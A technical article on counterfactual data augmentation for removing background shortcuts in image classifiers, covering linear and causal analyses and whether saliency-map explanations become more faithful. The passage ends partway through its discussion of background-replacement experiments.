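# Counterfactual data augmentation against spurious correlations in vision models, and its effect on the faithfulness of explanations

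## Shortcuts, edited training images and faithful explanations

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns labels to photographs after training on many that people have already labelled. Training favours any feature that predicts the label, even one unrelated to the label's meaning. If most training photographs of ducks show water, a network can score well by detecting water. In counterfactual data augmentation, researchers edit copies of the training photographs so that ducks and water no longer go together, then train the network on the originals and the copies. To show the effect, they often print heat maps of the image regions that mattered to the network's output. After retraining, the bright area may move from the lake to the duck. The heat map alone cannot establish that this is a better explanation, even if it looks like one, because that depends on which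 features the network now uses.

### Birds on water

A classifier might be trained to label birds as waterbirds or landbirds, using photographs in which 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. The bird is the core feature, because it determines the label. The background is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in these photographs without determining it. The statistical link between background and label is a spurious correlation, and it can vanish or reverse in new data, such as photographs of ducks on land.

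Water really does predict waterbirds, so ordinary statistics gives no reason to call this link spurious. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) borrows a criterion from causal reasoning. A feature is spuriously correlated with a label if intervening on the feature would not affect whether the label applies. Moving a duck from a lake to a forest leaves the label "waterbird" correct, whereas replacing the duck with a sparrow makes it wrong, so the background is the spurious feature.

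Training pictures don't always show which feature a network is meant to use. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with every star in the top right or bottom left and every moon in the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned location instead of shape. At least three rules fit the training pictures (shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), so testing on pictures with the same regularities can't reveal which one the network learned.

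Ordinary test accuracy hides the problem. A classifier that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever it detects water, and "landbird" otherwise, gets 95% of the test photographs right if they share the 95% link. Across the four combinations of label and background, however, it is right on all waterbirds over water and all landbirds over land, and wrong on every bird in the other two groups. Its average group accuracy, the mean of the four groups' accuracies, is (100 + 0 + 0 + 100) / 4 = 50%, the same as random guessing.

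*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) uses average group accuracy as its main measure and also reports the accuracy of the worst group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), who built the Waterbirds dataset on the 95% pattern, instead weight each group by its share of the training data in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. An ordinarily trained network reached 97.3% on that weighted average but only 60.0% in its worst group.

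To measure group accuracy, somebody must already suspect the background and label it in every test photograph. A low score on ducks over land is also only indirect evidence that the classifier relies on the background, since those ducks might be hard to recognise for other reasons. A reliance test is more direct, because it changes only the lake in a photograph and measures how much the classifier's output changes.

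### Two edits, one name

The obvious way to break a spurious correlation is to collect photographs of the missing cases. In *Grad-CAM*, an early example, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses using the top 250 image-search results for each. In these images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Heat maps showed that the network relied on faces and hairstyles. The researchers added images of male nurses and female doctors, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network. The original network's test accuracy was 82%, and the retrained network reached 90% on a more balanced test set.

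Where photographs of the rare combinations are scarce, image editing can create them. Given a photograph of a duck on a lake, labelled "waterbird", a label-preserving edit keeps the duck and replaces the lake with another background, such as a forest. A label-changing edit keeps the lake but removes the duck or turns it into a landbird, so "waterbird" is no longer correct. Adding label-preserving copies to the training set varies the background while the label stays fixed. Adding label-changing copies varies the label while the background stays fixed, so water alone is no longer enough to predict "waterbird".

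Chang, Adam and Goldenberg (2021), in *Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation*, tried both edits side by side. Let $x$ be the image, $r$ a mask with the value 1 on the bird and 0 elsewhere, and $\hat{x}$ some filling material. The edited copies are

$$x_{\text{keep}} = r \odot x + (1-r) \odot \hat{x}, \qquad x_{\text{change}} = (1-r) \odot x + r \odot \hat{x},$$

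where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The copy that keeps the bird enters training with its old label $y$ and the usual loss. The copy without the bird has the label "not $y$", and its loss is $-\log(1 - P(y))$, which grows as the network assigns more probability to the label of the bird that has gone.

The filling, the shape of the hole and the number of classes matter more than the formulas suggest. The filling can be flat grey, noise, shuffled pixels, tiles cut from the rest of the picture, or a background painted by a generative model. A hole cut precisely around a duck still has the duck's outline, so in one experiment Chang and his co-authors removed a whole rectangle. With only two labels, "not waterbird" is the same as "landbird", so the loss trains the network to label an empty lake "landbird". Painting in a sparrow would avoid this problem, but that edit is much harder.

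The literature uses "counterfactual" for both label-changing and label-preserving edits. Chang and colleagues reserve it for label-changing edits and call label-preserving ones "factual". Delzer and Bender use it for an edited image that makes the classifier change its answer. They call the counterfactual "true" if the core feature has changed and "false" if only the shortcut has. The augmentation method they study, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, discards the true counterfactuals and trains on the false ones under their original label. Because "we added counterfactuals" can describe opposite operations, a reader has to check whether the edits changed the bird.

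The idea came to vision models from work on text. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowd workers to turn negative film reviews positive and positive ones negative, keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. These label-changing edits leave a horror film a horror film, so genre does not predict the verdict within a pair. A recurrent network, a type of text model common at the time, scored 79.3% on original reviews and 55.7% on rewritten ones when trained only on originals. Training on both raised these scores to 81.7% and 92.0%. The score of BERT, a larger pretrained language model, dropped less on rewritten reviews even without training on them.

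Rewriting by hand is slow, at about five minutes per review according to Kaushik and colleagues. For photographs, Chang and his co-authors used pixel operations instead, though people still had to outline the object or draw a box around it. In Delzer and Bender's method, a generative image model produces the candidate edits, and a human expert, or a second classifier standing in for one, only labels each edited picture.

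### How explanations are made

Most explanations of image classifiers are attribution maps, also called saliency maps, which score each pixel or region by its contribution to the output. Methods for computing these scores differ a good deal.

Input gradients are the simplest saliency method. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear classifier, where the weight on a pixel shows how much that pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image $I_0$ its score for class $c$ is approximately linear, $S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b$, where $w$ is the derivative of the score with respect to the pixels, evaluated at $I_0$. The map shows the size of $w$ at each pixel and takes one backward pass to compute. It measures the effect of a tiny change, so a network that barely reacts to slightly darker water may still change its answer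 when a forest replaces the lake.

Grad-CAM, introduced by Selvaraju and his co-authors, works deeper in the network. A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of coarse grids, or feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each grid in the last convolutional layer and averages it over the grid to get one weight per grid. It then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero, which removes evidence against the class from the map. For the networks they used, the map had only 14 by 14 cells and was stretched to cover the photograph. The usual reason for accepting such coarseness, given in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), is that pixel gradients tend to be noisy and the deeper feature maps carry more information about the class.

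Shapley-based maps use a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the model's output as the payoff. A feature's score is the change it makes when it joins the others, averaged over every order in which the features could join. Suppose an image shows a duck on a lake, and the model's probability of "waterbird" is 0.50 with both regions hidden, 0.90 with only the lake visible, 0.60 with only the duck, and 0.96 with both. The lake adds 0.40 if revealed first and 0.36 if revealed second, so it scores 0.38. The duck adds 0.10 or 0.06, so it scores 0.08. Together the scores account for the whole rise of 0.46. The number of combinations doubles with every added region, so practical versions such as Deep SHAP approximate the scores. They also need something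 to put in place of a hidden region, and common simplifications treat features as independent, even though lakes and ducks, for example, tend to appear together.

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output in another way. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, begin with the final score and pass it back one layer at a time. Each unit hands its share to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

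$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}},$$

where $R_k$ is the share of unit $k$, $a_i$ the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ik}$ the weight between them. The total stays the same at every layer, so the pixel scores add up to the network's output. This bookkeeping guarantees less than it seems to. Bach and colleagues point out themselves that many divisions conserve the total and that some are meaningless. Their counterexample gives every pixel a share with the same sign as the output, so that nothing in the image ever counts against the answer.

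Counterfactual explanations are not maps at all. A generator changes the photograph as little as possible until the classifier changes its answer, and a person compares the two pictures. Delzer and Bender show this with a classifier that sorts faces into smiling and not smiling, trained on photographs where a bold watermark goes with smiles. One edited picture has a new mouth. In another the mouth is unchanged and the watermark is darker, which suggests that the classifier uses the watermark. The changed answer is an observed fact about the classifier, and that is a real advantage over a heat map. The reading "because of the watermark" still assumes that nothing else changed, and the edited picture has to remain a realistic photograph. Otherwise the generator may find an adversarial example, a faint noise pattern that flips the answer and tells people nothing. (Selvaraju and his co-authors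 also use the name "counterfactual explanation", but for a Grad-CAM map with the sign of the gradient reversed.)

Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) start *Do Explanations Explain?* from the observation that different attribution methods mark different features as important for a network's output. A single attribution map that highlights the duck is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the duck.

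### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish the plausibility of such maps from their faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. They wrote about language models, but the distinction applies equally to images. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reached the prediction. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

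Two of their guidelines apply to heat maps. People should not rate faithfulness, because they do not know how the model works; if they did, they would not need the explanation. Evaluations of faithfulness also should not use human-made answer keys, because these record what the model *should* do. Mask overlap scores a map against such a key, a human-drawn outline of the object, so it measures plausibility. Chang and his co-authors rely on this kind of evidence when they report in their abstract that augmentation increases the saliency on causal features, "providing better explanations".

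An evaluation of faithfulness has to involve the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a heat map as a claim about which parts of the input matter. This claim can be tested by erasing the parts with the highest scores and checking whether the model's output changes. The Grad-CAM paper contains an early version of this test. Patches of 2,510 images were covered one at a time, and the resulting changes in class score were compared with the maps. The rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, a variant of the input gradient. Grad-CAM's maps therefore agreed better with the measured changes, though still far from perfectly.

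Another common test judges an explanation method unfaithful if it explains two models differently when their predictions agree. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this test to the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The test goes wrong when models use shortcuts. A duck detector and a lake detector agree on every photograph if all the ducks are on lakes and none of the landbirds are, but a faithful method should give them different maps. The test is fair only if the comparison includes photographs of ducks on land.

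### Four cases

Suppose for simplicity that a classifier uses either the bird or the background, and that a map marks one or the other.

| The classifier uses | The map marks | Faithful? | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the bird | the bird | yes | yes |
| the bird | the background | no | no |
| the background | the bird | no | yes |
| the background | the background | yes | no |

Mask overlap gives a high score whenever the map marks the bird, so it cannot distinguish a sound classifier with a faithful map from a classifier that relies on the lake but has a misleading map. The second case is the judge's situation again, where the fault stays hidden until the classifier sees ducks away from water. When the classifier relies on the lake and the map marks the lake, the map scores poorly, but this is the most useful of the four combinations because it reveals the fault. The doctor and nurse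 maps were of this sort, and they led the researchers to the fault in their data. If the classifier uses the bird and the map marks the lake, somebody may try to repair a network that has no fault.

Some attribution methods produce unfaithful maps in practice. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes a way to detect them without assuming which regions a map should highlight. The setup combines several pictures into one input and gives each picture its own output unit, which the other pictures cannot influence. Any score on a region that cannot influence the output is therefore an error, and the setup revealed definite errors of this kind in attribution methods.

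Real cases are less clear-cut than those in the table, because a network can use both the bird and the background, in proportions that vary from photograph to photograph. This is one reason to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg do. A map also shows only which parts of the image a network uses, so a map that marks the whole bird is equally consistent with a network that uses the bird's outline and one that uses its plumage. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that classify by surface texture and largely ignore shape, and so label a cat with elephant skin as an elephant.

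### What "more faithful" would mean

Augmentation changes the model, whereas faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and a model. Write $M_0$ for the classifier before augmentation and $M_1$ for the classifier after it, $E(M)$ for the map that some fixed method produces, and $F(E(M), M)$ for the degree to which that map reflects what $M$ uses. The explanations have become more faithful only if

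$$F(E(M_1), M_1) > F(E(M_0), M_0).$$

Comparing the explanation maps before and after augmentation, $E(M_0)$ and $E(M_1)$, cannot establish whether augmentation made them more faithful. Suppose a network relies on the lake behind a bird, and its map correctly highlights the lake. If augmentation makes the network rely on the bird and the map moves to the bird, the map has changed but is as faithful as before. If the original map had misleadingly highlighted the bird and stayed there after the same retraining, it would have become faithful without changing. The map can also become less faithful while its overlap with the bird mask rises, if it moves to the bird but the network still relies on the lake.

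Each map therefore needs testing against the network that produced it, for example with deletion and insertion scores, which measure how the network's confidence changes as the marked regions are removed or restored. Jacovi and Goldberg allow that a method may be faithful enough for some models and not for others, so Grad-CAM's maps could be more or less faithful for a network retrained on edited photographs than for the original network.

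## What theory says about removing a shortcut with edited images

A model small enough to solve by hand shows what edited copies do to a classifier and what they do to its explanations. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, use one in which a few numbers stand in for each example. They had sentences in mind, but the birds fit just as well. The label $y$ is $+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird, with equal probability. A core feature $x_r$ and a shortcut $x_s$ both follow the label, each with its own noise:

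$$x_r \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_r, \sigma_r^2), \qquad x_s \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_s, \sigma_s^2),$$

where $\mathcal{N}(m, v)$ is a bell curve with mean $m$ and variance $v$. Given the label, the two features are independent.

The classifier computes the score $w_r x_r + w_s x_s$ and predicts "waterbird" if the score is positive. Training picks the weights that minimise the squared loss, the average of $(y - w_r x_r - w_s x_s)^2$. Both features enter the training data in the same way, so the classifier cannot learn from the data which one is the core feature.

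### A case in numbers

Let both means be 1, and let the variance be 1 for the core feature and 0.25 for the shortcut. The background is then the cleaner signal, as when a lake fills half the picture and the bird is small. At the minimum of the loss, its derivatives with respect to both weights are zero, which gives two equations:

$$\mathbb{E}[x_r^2]\,w_r + \mathbb{E}[x_r x_s]\,w_s = \mathbb{E}[x_r y], \qquad \mathbb{E}[x_r x_s]\,w_r + \mathbb{E}[x_s^2]\,w_s = \mathbb{E}[x_s y].$$

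A feature's average square is its squared mean plus its variance, which is 2 for the core feature and 1.25 for the shortcut. The other averages are all 1. The equations $2w_r + w_s = 1$ and $w_r + 1.25w_s = 1$ give $w_r = 1/6$ and $w_s = 4/6$. The shortcut (the background) gets four times the weight of the core feature (the bird) because it has a quarter of the variance.

Now suppose the training set also includes one label-changing copy of every image. The edit subtracts $2y$ from the core feature, which moves it to where the other class lies, flips the label, and leaves the shortcut unchanged. The product of shortcut and label averages $+1$ on the originals and $-1$ on the copies, where the same backgrounds have the opposite labels, so it averages 0 over the whole training set. The product of the two features also averages 0, for the same reason. The second equation becomes $1.25w_s = 0$,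 so the shortcut's weight is zero, and the first equation gives $w_r = 1/2$.

The result is still zero with other means and variances. It is also zero when a label-preserving edit keeps the bird and moves the background to the other class's typical value, because the correlation between background and label in the copies is then equal and opposite to that in the originals.

This cancellation needs accurate edits. Suppose the edit also flips the shortcut in a fraction $p$ of the copies, as when an editor turns a duck into a sparrow and the lake becomes grass. In those copies background and label agree again, so both products average $p$ instead of 0. Solving $2w_r + p\,w_s = 1$ and $p\,w_r + 1.25w_s = p$ gives

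$$w_s = \frac{p}{2.5 - p^2}, \qquad w_r = \frac{1.25 - p^2}{2.5 - p^2}.$$

At $p = 0.2$ the shortcut's weight is about 0.08. At $p = 1$ every copy flips both features, and the weights return to 1/6 and 4/6. The table also gives the resulting accuracies for birds on their usual background and on the background typical of the other class.

| Training data | Weight on core feature | Weight on shortcut | Accuracy, usual background | Accuracy, opposite background |
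|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0.17 | 0.67 | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| With perfect copies | 0.50 | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| With copies, shortcut flipped in 20% | 0.49 | 0.08 | 87.7% | 79.7% |
| With copies, shortcut flipped in 50% | 0.44 | 0.22 | 92.7% | 68.6% |

Perfect copies raise average group accuracy from 53.9% to 84.1%. They also lower accuracy by almost 15 points on birds in their usual places, because the classifier no longer uses a signal that worked well there.

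The number of copies also matters, and the same formula applies if $p$ is the remaining link between shortcut and label. If editors make perfect copies of only two thirds of the images, the remaining link is 0.2, as bad as flipping the shortcut in a fifth of the copies. Making two perfect copies of every image overcorrects, giving a remaining link of $-1/3$ and a shortcut weight of $-0.14$, so water would count as evidence against a waterbird for the classifier.

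Plyler and Chi (2025), in *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, study edits that leave unwanted information behind. Working with text, they found that repeating the augmentation can reduce the information shortcuts carry about the label, even when the first round of edits is very noisy.

### Edits that change only part of the bird

Most labels depend on more than one core feature. Suppose waterbirds differ from landbirds in both their bills and their feet, and each of these features has mean 1 and variance 1. With the same shortcut as before, ordinary training gives weights of 1/7 to the bill, 1/7 to the feet and 4/7 to the background. If the editor changes only the bill and flips the label, the edited copies of waterbird images show webbed feet and lakes with the label "landbird". Across the originals and copies together, neither the feet nor the background is then correlated with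 the label, so the classifier gives a weight of 1/2 to the bill and 0 to everything else. It ignores the feet, even though they are a core feature, because it can learn which features are core only from the edits, and these leave the feet unchanged when the label flips, as they do the background.

Label-preserving edits fail in the opposite way. They leave the whole bird intact, so no core feature loses its weight, but any shortcut that the editor overlooks, such as a photographer's watermark, keeps its link to the label. Label-changing edits would break that link, because any feature they leave unchanged then appears with both labels.

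Incomplete edits may still be better than none. A classifier that weighs bill and feet equally and ignores the background is right 92.1% of the time on either background, and one that uses only the bill is right 84.1% of the time. Ordinary training reaches 99.3% on usual backgrounds and 20.7% on opposite ones, an average of 60.0%. The shortcut in this example is so strong that removing it raises average accuracy even if the classifier also stops using the feet.

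With a weaker shortcut the edits can do net harm, as Joshi and He prove for a case where all variances are 1 and the core features together are exactly as informative as the shortcut. They measure error as the average squared difference between a classifier's scores and those of the ideal classifier that ignores the shortcut, on data where the shortcut is pure noise. Let $m$ be the edited feature's share of the core features' squared mean. Their proposition states that incomplete edits are worse than no augmentation if $m$ is below about 0.767. The proof contains a slip, however: it omits the covariance that the edited and unedited core features share through the label. With this term included, the error after incomplete edits is

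$$\frac{1-m}{2(1+m)},$$

compared with 1/6 for ordinary training, and the threshold is $m = 1/2$. The qualitative result survives, over a narrower range.

Joshi and He experimented only on text. One task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. They sorted human edits by type, such as inserting words or adding a negation, and trained a pretrained language model on 1,400 examples with one type of edit at a time. The model trained on insertions scored 79.3% on new insertions but only 55.0% on negations, while a model trained on as many ordinary examples scored about 69% on negations. With the number of examples held constant, training on more types of edit improved accuracy on a different dataset. For images, this problem mainly concerns piecemeal edits, such as a new mouth on an otherwise unchanged face. It is less of a concern when the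 whole duck is swapped for a sparrow, since that changes the bill and feet together.

### Where the correlation comes from

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, ask when a linear model would use a shortcut. In one version of their model, a hidden common cause influences both the core feature and the shortcut, but only the core feature influences the label. If the core feature is measured perfectly, the shortcut gets zero weight even without edits. If the measurement is noisy and every coefficient and variance is set to 1, the core feature gets a weight of 0.6 and the shortcut 0.2, because the shortcut partly compensates for the noise. They argue that the imperfect features a network learns from limited data have a similar effect.

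In Kaushik and colleagues' other version, the label causes the core feature, and the shortcut gets some weight even without measurement noise. Joshi and He use this kind of model. Editing breaks the link in both versions. Kaushik and colleagues call their analysis speculative and note that real text doesn't separate neatly into variables.

Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding*, apply causal analysis to images. A confounder is a common cause of two variables. For bird photographs it might be the photographer's choice of location, which affects both the species and the scenery. In their causal graph, confounders $U$ influence the core feature $Z_0$ and other attributes $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$, such as the background. The attributes together produce the image $X$, from which the network makes its prediction $\hat{Y}$. Besides the direct route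 from bird to prediction, there is a back-door path:

$$Z_0 \leftarrow U \rightarrow Z_i \rightarrow X \rightarrow \hat{Y}.$$

Along this path the prediction can agree with the bird although the network responds only to the background.

Two attributes are unconfounded if observing the value of one gives the same information about the other as setting that value by intervention. Reddy and colleagues measure confounding by how much the observed and interventional distributions differ, summed over both directions. In their causal graph, this sum is twice the mutual information of the two attributes, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, with 95% of each on their usual background, the sum is 1.43 bits.

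An intervention on an attribute deletes the arrows that lead into it. Label-changing edits intervene on the bird and delete the arrow from $U$ to $Z_0$, while label-preserving edits intervene on the background and delete the arrow from $U$ to $Z_i$. Either deletion alone removes the confounding between bird and background. CutMix, a common augmentation that pastes patches of one training image into another, does not remove it, because it intervenes on the finished image and each patch still shows the old combination of object and background.

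The proof applies to the edited images alone, but training usually mixes them with the originals. If 95% of the birds in the originals are on their usual background, and each image gets one copy with a background chosen by coin flip, then half the birds in the copies are on their usual background and the share in the mixture is 72.5%. Confounding falls from 1.43 bits to 0.30, which is still well above zero. In the linear example, coin-flip backgrounds correspond to $p = 0.5$ and leave the shortcut with a weight of 0.22. Removing the link completely requires either copies that reverse it or training on the edited images alone.

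Reddy and colleagues also compared augmentation methods on handwritten digits whose colour and background matched the digit in 95% of the training images but were unrelated to it in the test images. Ordinary training reached 50.1% accuracy. Adding digits from a conditional diffusion model, which generates an image of a requested class by removing noise step by step, raised this to 73.8%. Adding digits from a conditional GAN, an older type of generator that in theory performed the same intervention, lowered it to 41.0%. Repeating the rare images that broke the pattern gave 57.4%. The causal graph identifies suitable interventions, but accuracy depended at least as much on the generator that carried them out.

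### What an editor has to know

The causal analysis makes several assumptions that may not hold in practice. Its graph allows attributes to share causes but not to influence each other. This is an idealisation for photos of ducks, because ducks seek out lakes and so the animal influences the background. Someone must also know which attributes matter and label them. Finally, the process that turns attributes into an image must be invertible, meaning that the image determines every attribute, which isn't the case if reeds hide the duck's feet.

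The generator has to learn to separate bird from background using the confounded images themselves. Reddy and colleagues trained their conditional generators on the few images that broke the pattern. *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding*, an earlier paper from the group (Reddy, Sharma and colleagues, 2022), describes a method that learns to turn other red digits into red 7s by comparing the two sets. When nearly all red digits are 7s, the method has very few other red digits to learn from. Augmentation is therefore hardest to do well where the spurious correlation is strongest.

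Ambiguous inputs cause a further problem, which Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022) illustrate with product reviews in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*. The label is whether a review is helpful, and the shortcut is the reviewer's opinion of the product. An editor reads a positive review, assumes the reviewer liked the product and writes a negative copy. But the reviewer might have been sarcastic, and in their example a sarcastic reviewer who liked the product would have written in a neutral tone. The editor never writes the neutral copy, so the classifier can still treat neutral reviews differently. Mouli and colleagues prove that editing under only the most likely interpretation does not, in general, make a classifier invariant to the shortcut. They propose giving editors all the likely interpretations.

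### Networks that are not linear

In the linear model, the best weights depend only on averages over the training set, but in a neural network the order of learning also matters. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies a network with one hidden layer. The core feature combines two inputs. The label is $+1$ if they have opposite signs and $-1$ if they have the same sign, a pattern known as exclusive-or (XOR), so neither input predicts the label alone. The shortcut is a third input that agrees with the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples.

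They prove that the network learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. Once it classifies the majority of examples with confidence, those examples contribute very little to further learning, and the network hardly learns the core feature. If $\lambda$ is small enough, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority, even with enough data to learn the core feature if there were no shortcut. In their simulations with larger, constant $\lambda$, the network eventually learned the core feature in separate neurons but kept the shortcut.

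LaBonte and Muthukumar do not study augmentation, but their model implies that edited copies must raise $\lambda$ to 1/2 to remove the spurious correlation and leave only the XOR problem. Adding one copy of each example with the shortcut reversed would do this exactly. Less accurate copies would leave $\lambda$ below 1/2, and a network could then do well on ducks over land while still having neurons that respond to water and affect its output. The simulations do not show whether a network would keep a shortcut after edits had removed the correlation completely, because the data still contained it.

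Results in this area depend heavily on their assumptions. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) models training examples as players in a game and assumes that networks contain subnetworks specialised for different features. In that theory, computing each update from the whole dataset favours shortcuts, while computing it from small random batches favours core features. LaBonte and Muthukumar also train their network on random batches, but in their main theorem training favours the shortcut.

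A non-linear network can also exploit traces left by the editing. If every edited copy has a faint blur, for example, water goes with waterbirds in the sharp originals and with landbirds in the blurred copies. Neither water nor blur predicts the label alone, so a linear classifier gives both zero weight. Together they predict it well, because water without blur, or blur without water, indicates a waterbird. This is again the XOR pattern, which a network with one hidden layer can learn. On ordinary photographs, which have no blur, such a network would rely on the background as much as before, even though the edits had removed the correlation between background and label.

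### What happens to the explanation

For a linear classifier, weight times input is an exact explanation. The contributions $w_r x_r$ and $w_s x_s$ add up to the score, and setting a feature to zero changes the score by that feature's contribution. For a typical duck on a lake, where both features equal 1, the bird contributes 1/6 and the background contributes 4/6 before augmentation. After perfect augmentation, the bird contributes 1/2 and the background contributes 0.

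The bird's share of the total rises from 20% to 100%, so a map of these contributions would shift from the lake to the duck. The explanation changes because the classifier changed. Both explanations are exactly right about the classifier they describe, so faithfulness could not improve.

Augmentation can change faithfulness only where the explanation method makes errors, and these errors arise from the model's non-linearity. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) consider attribution methods that satisfy three common requirements. The scores must add up to the change in output from some baseline input, a feature with no effect must score zero, and the scores for a sum of models must be the sum of their scores. Any such method gives the gradient times the input's difference from the baseline, plus a remainder. They prove that, under a continuity condition,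 the size of the remainder is at most proportional to the model's maximum curvature. A linear model has no curvature, so all these methods agree on it. For a deep network, the bound allows large differences between them. Retraining on edited images might increase or reduce the curvature, and the theorem cannot be used to predict which.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) show in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that Shapley scores and Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from the baseline to the input, can be uninformative. With a single feature, the score equals the model's output at the input minus its average output over the baseline inputs. Changing the model far from the input can shift that average to any value without changing the model's behaviour near the input. A feature can therefore score zero even if small changes to it strongly affect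 the output, or get a large score even if small changes have no effect. For model classes as flexible as neural networks, no test based on these scores can guarantee better than random guessing at whether a model relies on a spurious feature. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model repeatedly with altered inputs instead, which is also how a reliance test works.

An impossibility theorem of this kind is about the worst models in a class, and training on edited photographs may never produce one of them. Still, in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments with trained image networks, the scores did little better than guessing, though the features were single pixels. The linear model has the opposite limitation, since it describes a best case in which every feature is a separate number and the explanation is exact. It works as a counterexample, but it cannot be used to determine $p$ for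 a real image editor or the error in Grad-CAM's map of a particular retrained network.

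## Controlled experiments that replace image backgrounds

In the linear model, researchers can read the weight on the background directly. For a real network, they have to put objects on new backgrounds and see what changes. Chang and colleagues did this with networks trained on their edited images. They measured accuracy on mismatched backgrounds, how strongly a new background influenced the predictions, and how well attribution maps matched the outline of the object. These measurements can be compared because they come from the same experiments, and they often disagree.

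### Where the test images come from

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built the ImageNet-9 dataset by sorting photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, into nine broad classes such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle. Each class has 5,045 training and 450 test images. They cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. In the Mixed-Same test set, a dog gets the background of another dog photograph. In Mixed-Rand, the background comes from a random class. In Mixed-Next, it comes from the next class on the list, so if birds follow dogs, every dog gets the background of a bird photograph.

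Cutting and pasting leaves rough edges, which may themselves lower accuracy. Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand both have these edges, so their difference in accuracy mainly reflects the class of the background. Xiao and colleagues call this difference the background gap. It was 13 to 22 percentage points for networks they trained on an enlarged ImageNet-9. Networks trained only on backgrounds still reached roughly 40 to 50% accuracy on the original photographs, where random guessing would give 11%.

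Training on randomly exchanged backgrounds raised accuracy on Mixed-Next by 22.3 points, and the retrained network did little better than chance on backgrounds alone. Xiao and colleagues also print saliency maps for two images, in which the retrained network's map covers more of the object. Two images are too few to establish a trend, but Chang and colleagues later scored such maps over whole test sets.

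Their second dataset was Waterbirds. They split its test images into 2,897 with the usual background and 2,897 with the opposite one, which they call "flipped".

The third, Caltech Camera Traps, contains 57,868 real photographs of 15 classes of animal, taken by motion- or heat-triggered cameras at 20 locations in the American Southwest. Some test images come from locations that also appear in the training set, and others come from new locations. The photographs keep their original backgrounds, and a new location can also bring different light or a different mix of species. Because the classes vary widely in size, Chang and colleagues report AUC instead of accuracy. AUC measures how reliably images of a class score higher for that class than other images do, with 50% being chance level.

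### Filling the hole

Chang's method makes one copy that keeps the object and one that removes it, using the two formulas given earlier. The network trains on both copies and the original, with the total loss

$$L = -\log P(y \mid x) \;-\; \log P(y \mid x_{\text{keep}}) \;-\; \log\bigl(1 - P(y \mid x_{\text{change}})\bigr).$$

The last term applies to the image that is "not $y$". If the network gives an empty lawn a 90% probability of being a dog, the term is 2.3, and at 10% it is 0.1. The loss does not favour any other class in particular. Chang and colleagues also tried asking for equal probabilities across all classes, but this worked poorly at removing the spurious correlation. Asking for equal probabilities across all classes except $y$ also worked less well than the loss they chose.

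They compared five ways to fill the hole left by the object:

- **Grey** sets every pixel to the same middle value.
- **Noise** combines smooth random colour with fine random variation in each pixel.
- **Shuffling** rearranges the pixels of the region, which keeps its colours and destroys its structure.
- **Tiling** finds the largest rectangle of background that does not touch the object and repeats it across the hole.
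- **Inpainting** uses a generative network, trained beforehand on ImageNet, to paint a plausible continuation of the scene.

For the copies that keep the object, they filled the background with noise, shuffled its pixels, or replaced it with tiled background from another class. They also tried an adversarial edit, which shifts each background pixel in the direction that most increases the network's error. They left exchanged backgrounds out of the ImageNet-9 comparison because its test sets are made the same way, which would have given the method an unfair advantage.

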